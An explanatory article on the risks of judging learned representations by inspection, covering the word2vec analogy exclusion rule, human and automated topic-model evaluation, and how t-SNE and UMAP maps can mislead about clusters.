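# Judging learned representations by inspecting examples: case studies, their risks and their controls

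## What it means to read a learned representation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and changes the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody specifies what should happen between input and output. A network that sorts photographs or predicts the next word of a text ends up with some internal way of encoding cats, plurals or past tenses. The numbers a trained model uses to encode its inputs are its learned representation.

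A unit is a single neuron or channel in the network. An activation is the value or set of values that part of the model takes on a given input, so a layer of 500 units turns a photograph into 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. A direction is a weighted combination of units along which researchers can measure an activation. An embedding is a vector that stands for an item such as a word. A feature is a unit or direction that someone has proposed as standing for one concept. Many recent features come from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

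A benchmark score measures the share of test questions a model gets right, but shows almost nothing about what the model has encoded. A classifier can do well on photographs of cows because it encodes cows or because it encodes pasture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, call networks "functionally equivalent" if they differ in architecture or parameters but give identical outputs across a dataset. Two such networks get the same score on that dataset but may have little in common internally, so researchers inspect the representations directly.

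### Three ways of looking

The easiest method is to read top-activating examples. A researcher runs a dataset through the model, records the value of one unit on every input, and looks at the inputs with the highest values. If the top nine pictures all show dogs' faces, the researcher labels the unit "dog faces". That label is a reading, a meaning that a person (or another model) assigns to a piece of learned structure. It is based on nine pictures out of perhaps a million, all from the top of the unit's range.

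Visualisation replaces the list with a picture. The picture may be a flat map of many embeddings, or an artificial input optimised to maximise a unit's value. The artificial input can mislead even when the optimisation works as designed. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. The "optimal" input for that neuron may be a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the noise that excites the neuron in practice.

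The third method is to study one case in detail, following a single input through the model to work out which internal parts contributed to the output. This gives far more detail than a list of examples, but only about one input.

All three end with a person deciding what something means, which leaves room for confirmation bias and cherry-picking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes and give it more weight. Cherry-picking means showing the examples that fit a reading and leaving out those that do not, whether or not this is deliberate. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people project their own thoughts onto inkblots. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". According to the survey, selected examples are acceptable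 as illustrations, but a method should not be judged by its best cases.

"This network contains a unit that responds to dogs' faces" is an existence claim, and one well-studied unit can establish it. "Units in this network usually stand for recognisable concepts" is a prevalence claim, which requires a sample of units chosen without regard to how they look. Readers tend to take a page of striking examples as evidence of prevalence when it only supports existence, and this mistake causes much of the harm.

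### The word-vector analogy

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) gave a famous reading of a learned representation in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They examined a network trained to predict the next word of a text, whose input layer is a lookup table with one vector per word. They found that pairs of words in the same relation tend to differ by roughly the same vector, which they called an offset. For example, the offset from "apple" to "apples" resembles the offset from "car" to "cars", and "King − Man + Woman" gives a vector very close to "Queen".

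To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", the method scales all vectors to length 1 and computes

y = king − man + woman

The sum y almost never exactly matches a word's vector, so a search finds the word in the vocabulary whose vector has the greatest cosine similarity to y, meaning the smallest angle to it. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time.

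In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper that introduced word2vec, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) observed that earlier researchers typically printed a table of words with their nearest neighbours and judged it intuitively. They instead used a test set of 19,544 analogy questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word. This looked like progress over inspection. However, the search for an answer excluded the words in the question, a rule the paper mentions in a parenthesis ("we discard the input question words during this search"). The formula in the paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig omits this rule.

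Much of the result depends on excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the search with every word allowed. Given "man is to woman as king is to what?", which has the same vector sum as "man is to king as woman is to what?", this search strongly tends to return "king". Over the whole test set, it returned the third word of the question 93% of the time and the second word 5%, which leaves at most 2% for correct answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the comparison on the widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when they allowed the input words. The second word came back more often than the third, the reverse of Linzen's result, but the typical wrong answer was again a word from the question,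 as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

A little algebra shows why. With vectors of length 1, "queen" beats "king" in the search only if

(queen − king) · (woman − man) > 1 − king · queen

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. The left side grows as the two offsets point the same way. The right side measures how far apart "king" and "queen" lie to begin with. If both offsets have the same length, the condition says that the angle between them must be under 60 degrees, a cosine above 0.5. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured the offsets of ten standard gender pairs, such as she–he and woman–man, and found an average cosine of 0.5 between them. Offsets between random words average 0.00. So there is a real common direction here, far beyond chance, and it is still only about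 strong enough to reach the threshold. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) comes to a similar diagnosis for the test as a whole: the offsets are not similar enough to support the arithmetic.

Readers credit the geometry of the vectors with correct answers that are partly due to the exclusion rule. The rule is defensible because, as Linzen grants, a person solving the puzzle would not answer "king" either. But once the question words are excluded, the answer is often just the nearest remaining neighbour. Linzen tested this with a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the word closest to the third word of the question. It solved 70% of the plural questions. Moving in the *opposite* direction from the offset still solved 45% of them.

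### Doctors, programmers and apples

The rule did more harm when researchers turned analogies into evidence of prejudice. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, reported the analogy of their title from the Google News vectors, along with "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". The obvious unprejudiced answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is "doctor". The standard code cannot return it, because "doctor" is one of the input words. Nissim and colleagues edited the code to lift the ban and compared the answers:

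| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Zhang and colleagues attribute "homemaker" ranking next to plain similarity. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine of 0.77 against an average of 0.13 for random pairs. Subtracting one and adding the other therefore moves the starting point only a short way, and the search finds a term close to where it began. "Homemaker" is close to "computer programmer", with a cosine of 0.50.

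Their best demonstration applies the method to words unrelated to gender or prejudice. Asked "man is to apple as woman is to what?", the method answers "apples", which is simply the plural. They then used man and woman as the model pair for 550 word pairs from the standard test set that have no connection with gender. The method produced the expected partner for 22% of all the pairs and for 76% of the plurals. If the offset between man and woman represented gender, it should not be able to complete these pairs.

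The famous analogy does not prove that word vectors contain stereotypes, but Nissim and colleagues insist that they do, and Bolukbasi and colleagues have evidence that does not depend on the exclusion rule. They measured each occupation's position along the direction from "he" to "she", and the positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51).

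Nissim and colleagues also document how expectation shapes what gets reported. A researcher who can choose from a long list of candidate answers can illustrate nearly anything. In 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues published the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally reversed the query, and their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Because they had looked down the list of candidate answers, they still found the biased examples they were looking for. They corrected the error in later versions. When Nissim and colleagues reran a query from one of these versions, using the standard formula and allowing input words as answers, the reported answer ranked about 7,172nd on average. Manzini and colleagues had not made clear which formula they used.

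### Four questions to ask of a reading

The history of this equation raises four questions that apply to any reading of learned structure: whether readers agree on the pattern, whether it holds beyond the examples shown, whether training created it, and whether the model uses it. A reading can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

Agreement among readers is the easiest to check and the most often assumed. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked it by having a program generate 150 analogies for the pair she–he and asking ten crowd workers about each. At least five of the ten rated 72 of the analogies, fewer than half, as gender-appropriate, and at least five saw a gender stereotype in 29. The pairs most often quoted, like queen–king and nurse–surgeon, come from this list.

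Whether the pattern holds beyond the examples depends heavily on which words and questions are tested. With the exclusion rule in place, Linzen's main set of vectors solved 60% of the test overall, but between 13% and 90% depending on the category. Reversing the questions changes only the sign of the offset, yet it cut accuracy on American cities and their states from 69% to 17%. Many cities share a state, so a state does not determine a single city. Averages also hid differences between models. Three sets of vectors scored 53%, 60% and 58%, but the one that scored 53% had the largest lead over the baselines that ignore part or all of the offset, so it gave the best evidence for consistent offsets. Zhang and colleagues found that results also changed with the word pair used to define gender. On one measure of bias, "surgeon" is male if the pair is "she" and "he", but female if it is "woman"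 and "man".

Testing whether training produced a pattern requires a null comparison, which applies the same inspection to material that lacks the claimed structure. For neural networks, this is usually an untrained copy. Random word vectors would solve analogies no better than guessing, so training matters, but the pattern may have come from the text rather than the network. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) trace analogies to the statistics of text and note that nothing in the training procedure aims at them. Word2vec vectors approximately compress a table that records, for each pair of words, how much more often they occur together than independent words would. Allen and Hospedales prove that the vector for queen equals king − man + woman plus explicit error terms. The errors are small when "man" and "queen" together predict the same surrounding words as "woman" and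 "king" together, and when the words within each pair depend on each other to a similar degree.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, get analogies without a neural network by factorising a table of how often words occur together in Wikipedia. Accuracy barely dropped when they deleted the counts for the word pairs being tested, such as king with queen and man with woman. They argue that each attribute of a word (royal, feminine, plural) affects how often it occurs with words throughout the vocabulary, so a few missing entries hardly matter. On this account, the parallelogram formed by the vectors for man, woman, king and queen largely reflects a pattern in English text.

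Word2vec learns by predicting words from their neighbours, a task that never involves subtracting "man" from "king"; the experimenter does that afterwards. Testing whether a model relies on a structure requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the internal activation and observes what happens to the output. Leavitt and Morcos regard the claim that a model relies on a structure as the stronger kind of hypothesis, since proof that something exists seldom shows that it matters to the network. They cite a well-known neuron in a text-predicting network whose value tracks whether a passage is positive or negative in sentiment. When other researchers switched it off, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. That result counts against the view that the neuron is where the network represents sentiment, but it does not prove that the network makes no use of the neuron,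 because other units may carry the same information and compensate for its removal.

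## Topic models: lists of words and the odd-word-out test

A decade before anyone subtracted "man" from "king", researchers were already reading meaning into topic models. A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of documents. It needs no labels. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and training works out two sets of numbers from which words occur in which documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over the entire vocabulary. Each document is a mixture of topics, say 70% of one and 30% of another. The probability of finding word w in document d is then

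P(w | d) = Σₖ P(w | topic k) × P(topic k | d)

If "film" has probability 0.02 in the first topic and 0.001 in the second, its probability in this document is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.014. The best-known model of this kind is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. LDA calculates word probabilities from its topics, so we don't need an intervention to show that it uses them, but people may not find the topics meaningful.

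A topic covers thousands of words, but people only read the first few. In a fifty-topic LDA model of New York Times articles, one topic begins "play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director, stage", which is easy to label. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed that most papers on topic models either displayed examples like this or asserted that the topics were meaningful. Those papers often reported held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model gives to documents kept out of training. This measures how well the model predicts text but doesn't evaluate the topics themselves.

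Researchers then built arguments on the labels. In 2008 David Hall, Daniel Jurafsky and Christopher Manning labelled one topic from an archive of computational linguistics papers "Classical MT" (machine translation) and another "Statistical MT", and used them to argue that the field had gone through a paradigm shift. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that Hall and his colleagues never explained how they chose the labels. The top words of the "classical" topic include "japanese", "method", "case", "dictionary" and "figure", and another reader could easily have labelled the topic differently.

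### Spotting the intruder

Chang and colleagues turned reading word lists into a test with right and wrong answers, called word intrusion. A program picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words and adds a sixth, the intruder. The intruder has a low probability in this topic but a high one in another, so it does not stand out merely by being rare. A person sees the six words in random order and has to find the one that does not belong.

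One of their illustrations is the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow. Five of the words are animals, so most people pick "apple". With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire, people can only guess. The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of people who find the true intruder:

MP = (number of people who pick the intruder) / (number of people who answer)

If eight people see the animal list, and seven choose "apple" and one chooses "horse", model precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would average 1/6, about 0.17. Because the program picks topics at random, the average precision across them can support a prevalence claim.

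Model precision is the share of raters who pick the true intruder, so it can be low even when raters agree with each other. One topic in the New York Times model had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top five words. Seven of the eight raters picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic, so model precision was at most 0.125.

The second task, topic intrusion, tests the other half of the model, the mixture of topics in each document. A person sees the title and first few sentences of a document along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's most probable topics and the fourth is a random choice from its improbable ones. The person again has to find the intruder. Some mistakes here are worse than others, so the score, topic log odds, takes into account how much weight the model gave to the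 topic that the person wrongly rejected:

TLO = average over people of [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen)]

where θ is the topic's share of the document. A correct answer contributes zero, which is also the best possible average. Say the true intruder has a share of 0.01, and two of eight people instead reject a topic with a share of 0.20. Each of them contributes log(0.01/0.20), about −3.0, and the average is −0.75. In the Wikipedia data, an article on a specific subject such as the Lindy Hop scored close to zero. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored near the bottom.

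### Better predictions, less readable topics

The study compared three models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest, fits each document's mixture of topics separately. LDA assumes that all the mixtures come from a common distribution, and the correlated topic model (CTM) also learns which topics tend to occur together. Chang and colleagues fitted each model to 8,447 New York Times articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics, and held back a fifth of the documents to measure likelihood. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each ten-item job, for 7 to 15 cents.

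CTM generally predicted the held-out documents best but did worst on the tests with human judges. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI (closer to zero is better). LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and model precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. Topic log odds stayed nearly constant for LDA and pLSI, whatever the number of topics, but fell for CTM as its predictions improved.

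This is strong evidence that likelihood cannot be used to measure whether topics are meaningful, but weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics worse. CTM learns which topics tend to occur together, so its intruders may come from a closely related topic and be harder to spot, as the authors suggest. Eight is also a small number of raters. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that comparing models reliably takes at least fifteen raters per topic.

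### Replacing people with word counts

Human raters are slow and cost money, and developers wanted a number they could compute after every training run. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found automated scores that rose and fell with human judgments, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. The score that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It uses a large reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, to count how often two words occur within a short window of text, typically ten words:

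NPMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

If two words each occur in one window in 1,000, and both occur in one window in 10,000, they occur together 100 times as often as independent words would. Their normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is log 100 divided by log 10,000, which is 0.5. Independent words score 0, and words that only occur together score 1. A topic's coherence score combines the NPMI values of all pairs of its top words.

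Lau and colleagues had validated the NPMI score on models like LDA. Developers then applied it to neural topic models, many of which use word vectors. Those vectors already reflect how often words occur together, so a neural model can score well on NPMI without giving users a better account of the documents. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed forty papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed superior coherence, and found no human evaluation in any of them.

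A later study had people judge fifty topics from each of three models on both Wikipedia and the New York Times. The models were LDA, a neural model called D-VAE, and the Embedded Topic Model, which builds on word vectors. People found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time, about as often as in 2009. By NPMI, D-VAE was clearly the best model and LDA clearly second. Human judgments separated the models far less clearly. D-VAE did better on word intrusion, while LDA did better when people rated topics on a three-point scale.

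Across individual topics, automated scores correlated with human scores at between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the metric, the task and the corpus used for counting. One rater's scores correlated at 0.75 with the average of the other raters' scores, so the raters agreed on a good deal that the metrics did not capture.

To test how this affects model choice, Hoyle and colleagues drew two random sets of 50 topics from their pool, treated them as the output of two models, and repeated this 1,000 times. When NPMI showed a significant difference between the sets, human scores showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases. The best automated metric made this error about a fifth of the time. A better coherence score in a paper may therefore reflect an improvement that readers would not notice.

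Some of the topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most help to explain why. All four come from the New York Times:

| First words of the topic | NPMI | Mean rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
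| city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI gives high scores to obscure words that nearly always appear together, like the abbreviations in the first row. Raters said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. The second row also shows a weakness in the human test. People found the intruder barely more often than by guessing, even though the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. Leaving out raters who did not know the words improved D-VAE's human scores, but the automated metrics still exaggerated the differences between models.

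### Are the topics different from each other?

A model could pass the word intrusion test with fifty slightly different topics about baseball. Developers usually check for this with a diversity score, the proportion of top words that are unique across topics. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) added a test with human judges, called topic word mixing. A person sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half the items contain the top eight words of one topic, and the rest combine the top four words of each of two topics. The program picks pairs of topics that are close together to make the decision hard.

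The study tested six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Ten philosophy students gave nearly 4,000 answers, with half of the students working on word intrusion and half on mixing. Top2Vec, which finds topics by clustering document vectors, had the best automated coherence (between 0.72 and 0.80 on the popular C_v metric) but came last on word intrusion, at 69%. BERTopic, another clustering method, had the second-lowest coherence but came first on word intrusion, at 90%.

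Diversity scores matched people's judgments better. Top2Vec had almost no overlap between its topics and also came first on topic word mixing, though the other models differed less in people's judgments than in their diversity scores. The mixing result is less secure than the intrusion result because the students agreed with each other less. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.27 on mixing and 0.69 on word intrusion.

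Prouteau and colleagues also found that intruders closer in meaning to the topic were harder to spot. The usual word intrusion procedure does not control for this, so some models get easier items than others. Top2Vec and BERTopic probably got easier items. Correcting for difficulty lowered BERTopic's score by a little over one percentage point and left the ranking of the six methods unchanged, which makes Top2Vec's last place seem, if anything, better supported.

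### Good lists, badly described documents

A topic model also assigns topics to each document, but a word list gives no information about those assignments. To show this, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, built a baseline by grouping ready-made word2vec vectors into 100 clusters and treating each as a topic. One topic began "prohibited, forbid, prohibiting, prohibits", and another "river, creek, lake, rivers". They gave each document a share of every topic based on how close the document's average word vector was to the cluster.

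On Associated Press news, this baseline's clusters had the best coherence of five models, with an NPMI of 0.18 against 0.16 for LDA. But the clusters described the articles poorly. In the topic intrusion task, people found the intruder for only 39% of the baseline's documents, against 84% for LDA. When they rated each document's top topic from 0 to 3, the baseline averaged 0.41 and LDA 1.26.

The same experiment exposed a fault in topic log odds. The baseline scored −0.12, close to perfect and far better than LDA's −0.78. The baseline gives every topic nearly the same share of every document, so the logarithms in the formula almost cancel whichever topic a person picks. Anyone who had combined coherence with topic log odds to choose a model would have chosen the baseline. Bhatia and colleagues recommend counting correct answers instead, as in word intrusion.

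### Language models as raters

Researchers have recently begun to use language models instead of human raters, as they also do when labelling and scoring features inside neural networks. Many give the language models the same tasks that human raters were given. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduced a neural topic model, used GPT-4 to rate word lists and find intruders, and reported that its own model performed best.

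Hingmire and colleagues compared this kind of rating with the judgments of 36 people, who each studied five topics and explained their labels. GPT-3.5 gave the same scores to a topic about logic and a topic about neural networks, but people found the neural networks topic easier to interpret on every measure. Across fifteen topics, the correlations between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's judgments were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model might well draw finer distinctions, but its ratings would still be based only on a list of words.

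Other methods have the language model read documents. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) have it write keywords for a document, then compare these with the words to which the topic model gives the highest probability in that document. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), a language model is given the topics that two topic models assign to the same document and picks the better description.

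*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough of these tests and the closest to how people work with topics. Participants saw fifteen keywords and seven documents from a topic and wrote a label for it. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how well seven further documents fitted their label. One of these seven was always a control with almost no connection to the topic. Because the further documents were held out when participants wrote the label, the procedure tests whether an interpretation extends beyond the material that suggested it.

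At least four people worked on each of 48 topics, taken from three models and two collections. On Wikipedia articles, agreement about which documents fitted a topic was 0.71 for LDA and a little over 0.5 for two newer models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, it was below 0.4 for all three. Agreement reached 0.80 on groups built from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task itself did not cause the low agreement. NPMI had no meaningful positive correlation with the human evaluations, with values ranging from −0.18 to 0.01.

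The better language models judged individual documents about as reliably as a randomly chosen person from the study. They did less well at ranking whole topics, where nearly all correlations with the human ranking were below 0.5, but a single person did little better. When several people disagree about a topic, that is a strong sign that the topic is poor. A language model standing in for one person cannot show this disagreement, which is hard to fix by improving the model.

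### What the analyst wants to know

Even a topic that is coherent, distinct and faithful to its documents may be useless for the user's task. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words*, Dasgupta, Poulis and Tosh (2019) ask whether a news collection should have one topic for sports or separate ones for football, basketball and the Olympics. The separate topics describe the articles more exactly, but some users don't care about the distinction. Either version could pass the word intrusion test, and nothing in the collection determines which is right.

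A reader's label for a list can also depend on what the reader already knows and on the order of the words. Hingmire and colleagues showed software developers a topic that began "lock, thread, locking, transaction". One labelled it "Operating Systems", after a university course, and another thought of databases. A reader of a topic about logic took the label from the first two words and admitted that a different order might have produced a different label. One participant, working in 2024, thought a topic from US Senate speeches containing "russia" and "ukraine" was about the current war, although the researchers had told participants that the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017. High agreement between readers would not have ruled out this mistake, since other readers in 2024 were likely to have the same war in mind.

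Hingmire and colleagues also discuss a 2022 paper by Egami and colleagues, who fitted a topic model to written answers from a survey about immigration. Two of its topics share five of their ten top words, including the stems of "country", "illegal" and "deport". After careful checking, Egami and colleagues labelled one topic "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". Almost anyone could pick out a stray word about baseball from either list, but this would not show that respondents in the first topic wanted prison and those in the second did not, which can only be established by reading their answers.

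## Two-dimensional maps of embeddings and the clusters people see in them

A topic model gives its readers words, but an embedding gives them several hundred numbers per item, which nobody can interpret by eye. Researchers therefore often draw embeddings as a map, with one dot for each word, sentence, image or cell and similar items close together. They look for clumps of dots, colour the dots by a known category and label the clumps.

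Every two-dimensional map of embeddings distorts the data. On a page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, but four can in three dimensions, and 501 can in 500 dimensions. A flat map can't preserve all those distances, so every method has to change some of them.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest common method, finds the directions along which the data vary most and uses the top two as axes. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so a reader can look up what it measures, but the map omits variation in all other directions. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, gives the example of handwritten digit images, where two linear axes do poorly and the newer method UMAP tends to produce ten clumps, one for each digit. UMAP and its predecessor t-SNE are designed to keep near neighbours together, but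 their axes can't be interpreted as PCA's can.

### How t-SNE draws a map

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It starts by turning distances between the original points into probabilities. For each point i, it calculates how likely every other point j is to count as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

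where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two points and the sum runs over all points except i. Suppose that i has only three companions, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and that σᵢ is 1. Their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

The number σᵢ sets how far point i "looks", and it differs from point to point. The user doesn't choose it directly. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the program finds the σᵢ that gives each point that perplexity. Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours: a point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30. The point with three companions has a perplexity of about 1.7, since most of its probability goes to one of them. The program then averages the two directions to get one value per pair, with n the number of points:

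Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

For the dots on the page, at positions y, t-SNE uses a different curve:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ,ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve has a heavier tail, so it falls off more slowly with distance. With σ at 1, the exponential curve drops to 0.011 at a distance of 3, while the curve for the page reaches that value at about 9.4. Leaving aside the sums in the denominators, two points 3 units apart in the data would have to be more than 9 units apart on the page to match. This stretching is deliberate, because a page has much less room than a 500-dimensional space and moderately distant points would otherwise crowd into the middle.

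Finally, the program moves the dots to make the two sets of probabilities agree, by reducing

loss = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

over all pairs. Each term carries the weight Pᵢⱼ, so drawing true neighbours far apart costs a lot, while misjudging the distance between two remote points costs little. The program starts from some initial layout and stops when small moves no longer help. Many layouts meet that condition, and a different start can lead to a different one.

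UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), introduced in 2018, works similarly to t-SNE. It links each item to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and arranges the dots by pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart. Unlike t-SNE, it does not convert the similarities into one probability distribution over all pairs, and it has a setting for how tightly the dots can pack.

### Which parts of the picture to believe

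The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map means little. t-SNE gives each point its own Gaussian width σᵢ, chosen so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. If all the distances in a cluster were ten times as large, σᵢ would grow tenfold and the neighbour probabilities within the cluster would stay the same. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore cover similar areas on the map.

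The distance between two clusters is also unreliable, because pairs of distant points have almost no weight in the loss. Two neighbouring clusters may be no more alike than two at opposite edges of the map. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) lists the belief that distance between clusters reflects similarity as a common mistake.

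UMAP can show gaps between points even when the data has no separate groups. Irizarry drew 100 random points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which forms one continuous cloud, and UMAP split them up. Gaps are the feature people are most tempted to read meaning into, because a gap looks like a boundary between kinds.

Closeness is the safest thing to read from a map, because both methods are designed to preserve it. Two dots side by side were probably neighbours in the data, though a careful reader would check this in the original space. Earlier theoretical work showed that t-SNE will draw round, well-separated clusters in the data as clusters on the map. But a reader has to infer in the other direction, from clusters on the map to clusters in the data, and that inference is not valid.

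### The proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measured how separate clusters are with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters far apart and 0 when there is no separation.

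Their main theorem says that for any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's but which has exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A possible map here is any layout at which the loss has zero gradient, which is where the program can stop. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with almost no separation between clusters.

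Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities and the map stay the same.

t-SNE can draw the same map for clusters that are well separated and clusters that are barely separated. If every pair within a cluster is at distance 1 and every pair across two clusters is at distance 10, the silhouette score is (10 − 1)/10, or 0.9. Adding 9,900 to every squared distance puts pairs within a cluster √9,901 apart, about 99.5, and pairs across clusters √10,000 apart, or 100. The score falls to 0.005, but t-SNE draws the same picture. Bergam and colleagues prove that points with such distances always exist if there are enough dimensions. They built an "impostor" of this kind from a well-known dataset of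 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from that of the original data.

The impostor preserves the ranking of distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours in the same order as before. The clusters on the map therefore have some basis in the data, but the map does not show how strong they are. Whether this is a fault depends on the data. In high dimensions, independent noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a method that ignores this addition may recover groups that the noise has nearly hidden. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this, and show two clusters staying visible on the map as the number of dimensions grows from 250 to 4,000 and the raw distances become nearly equal.

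t-SNE maps are also fragile when all the points are almost the same distance apart, because changing those distances by 1% is enough to produce a completely different map. Adding a single point can have a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly, and added one point at the overall average. In that many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others, and t-SNE no longer separated the two clusters.

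They ran a version of this on embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 artificial points between the groups halved the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 extreme outliers did not lower the score, but t-SNE had placed the outliers inside the ordinary clusters. The paper proves that no t-SNE map of a large dataset can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point is. In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed most of the fraudulent records in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

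The theorems do not cover UMAP. In preliminary experiments, UMAP also produced nearly the same clusters for the impostor cells, though in different positions, and it was less sensitive to a single added point.

### Running it again

A cautious analyst may run the program several times and trust whatever stays the same. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) tested how much the maps vary between runs. They applied UMAP with default settings to 31 datasets, including word vectors and handwritten digits, and made 1,000 maps of each of the smaller datasets. They then shifted, rotated and scaled the maps to line them up and measured the remaining differences.

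The results varied much more for some datasets than for others. For 200 points forming two circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Two analysts using the same data and settings could therefore honestly report different counts, and an analyst who wanted a particular count could repeat the runs until it appeared.

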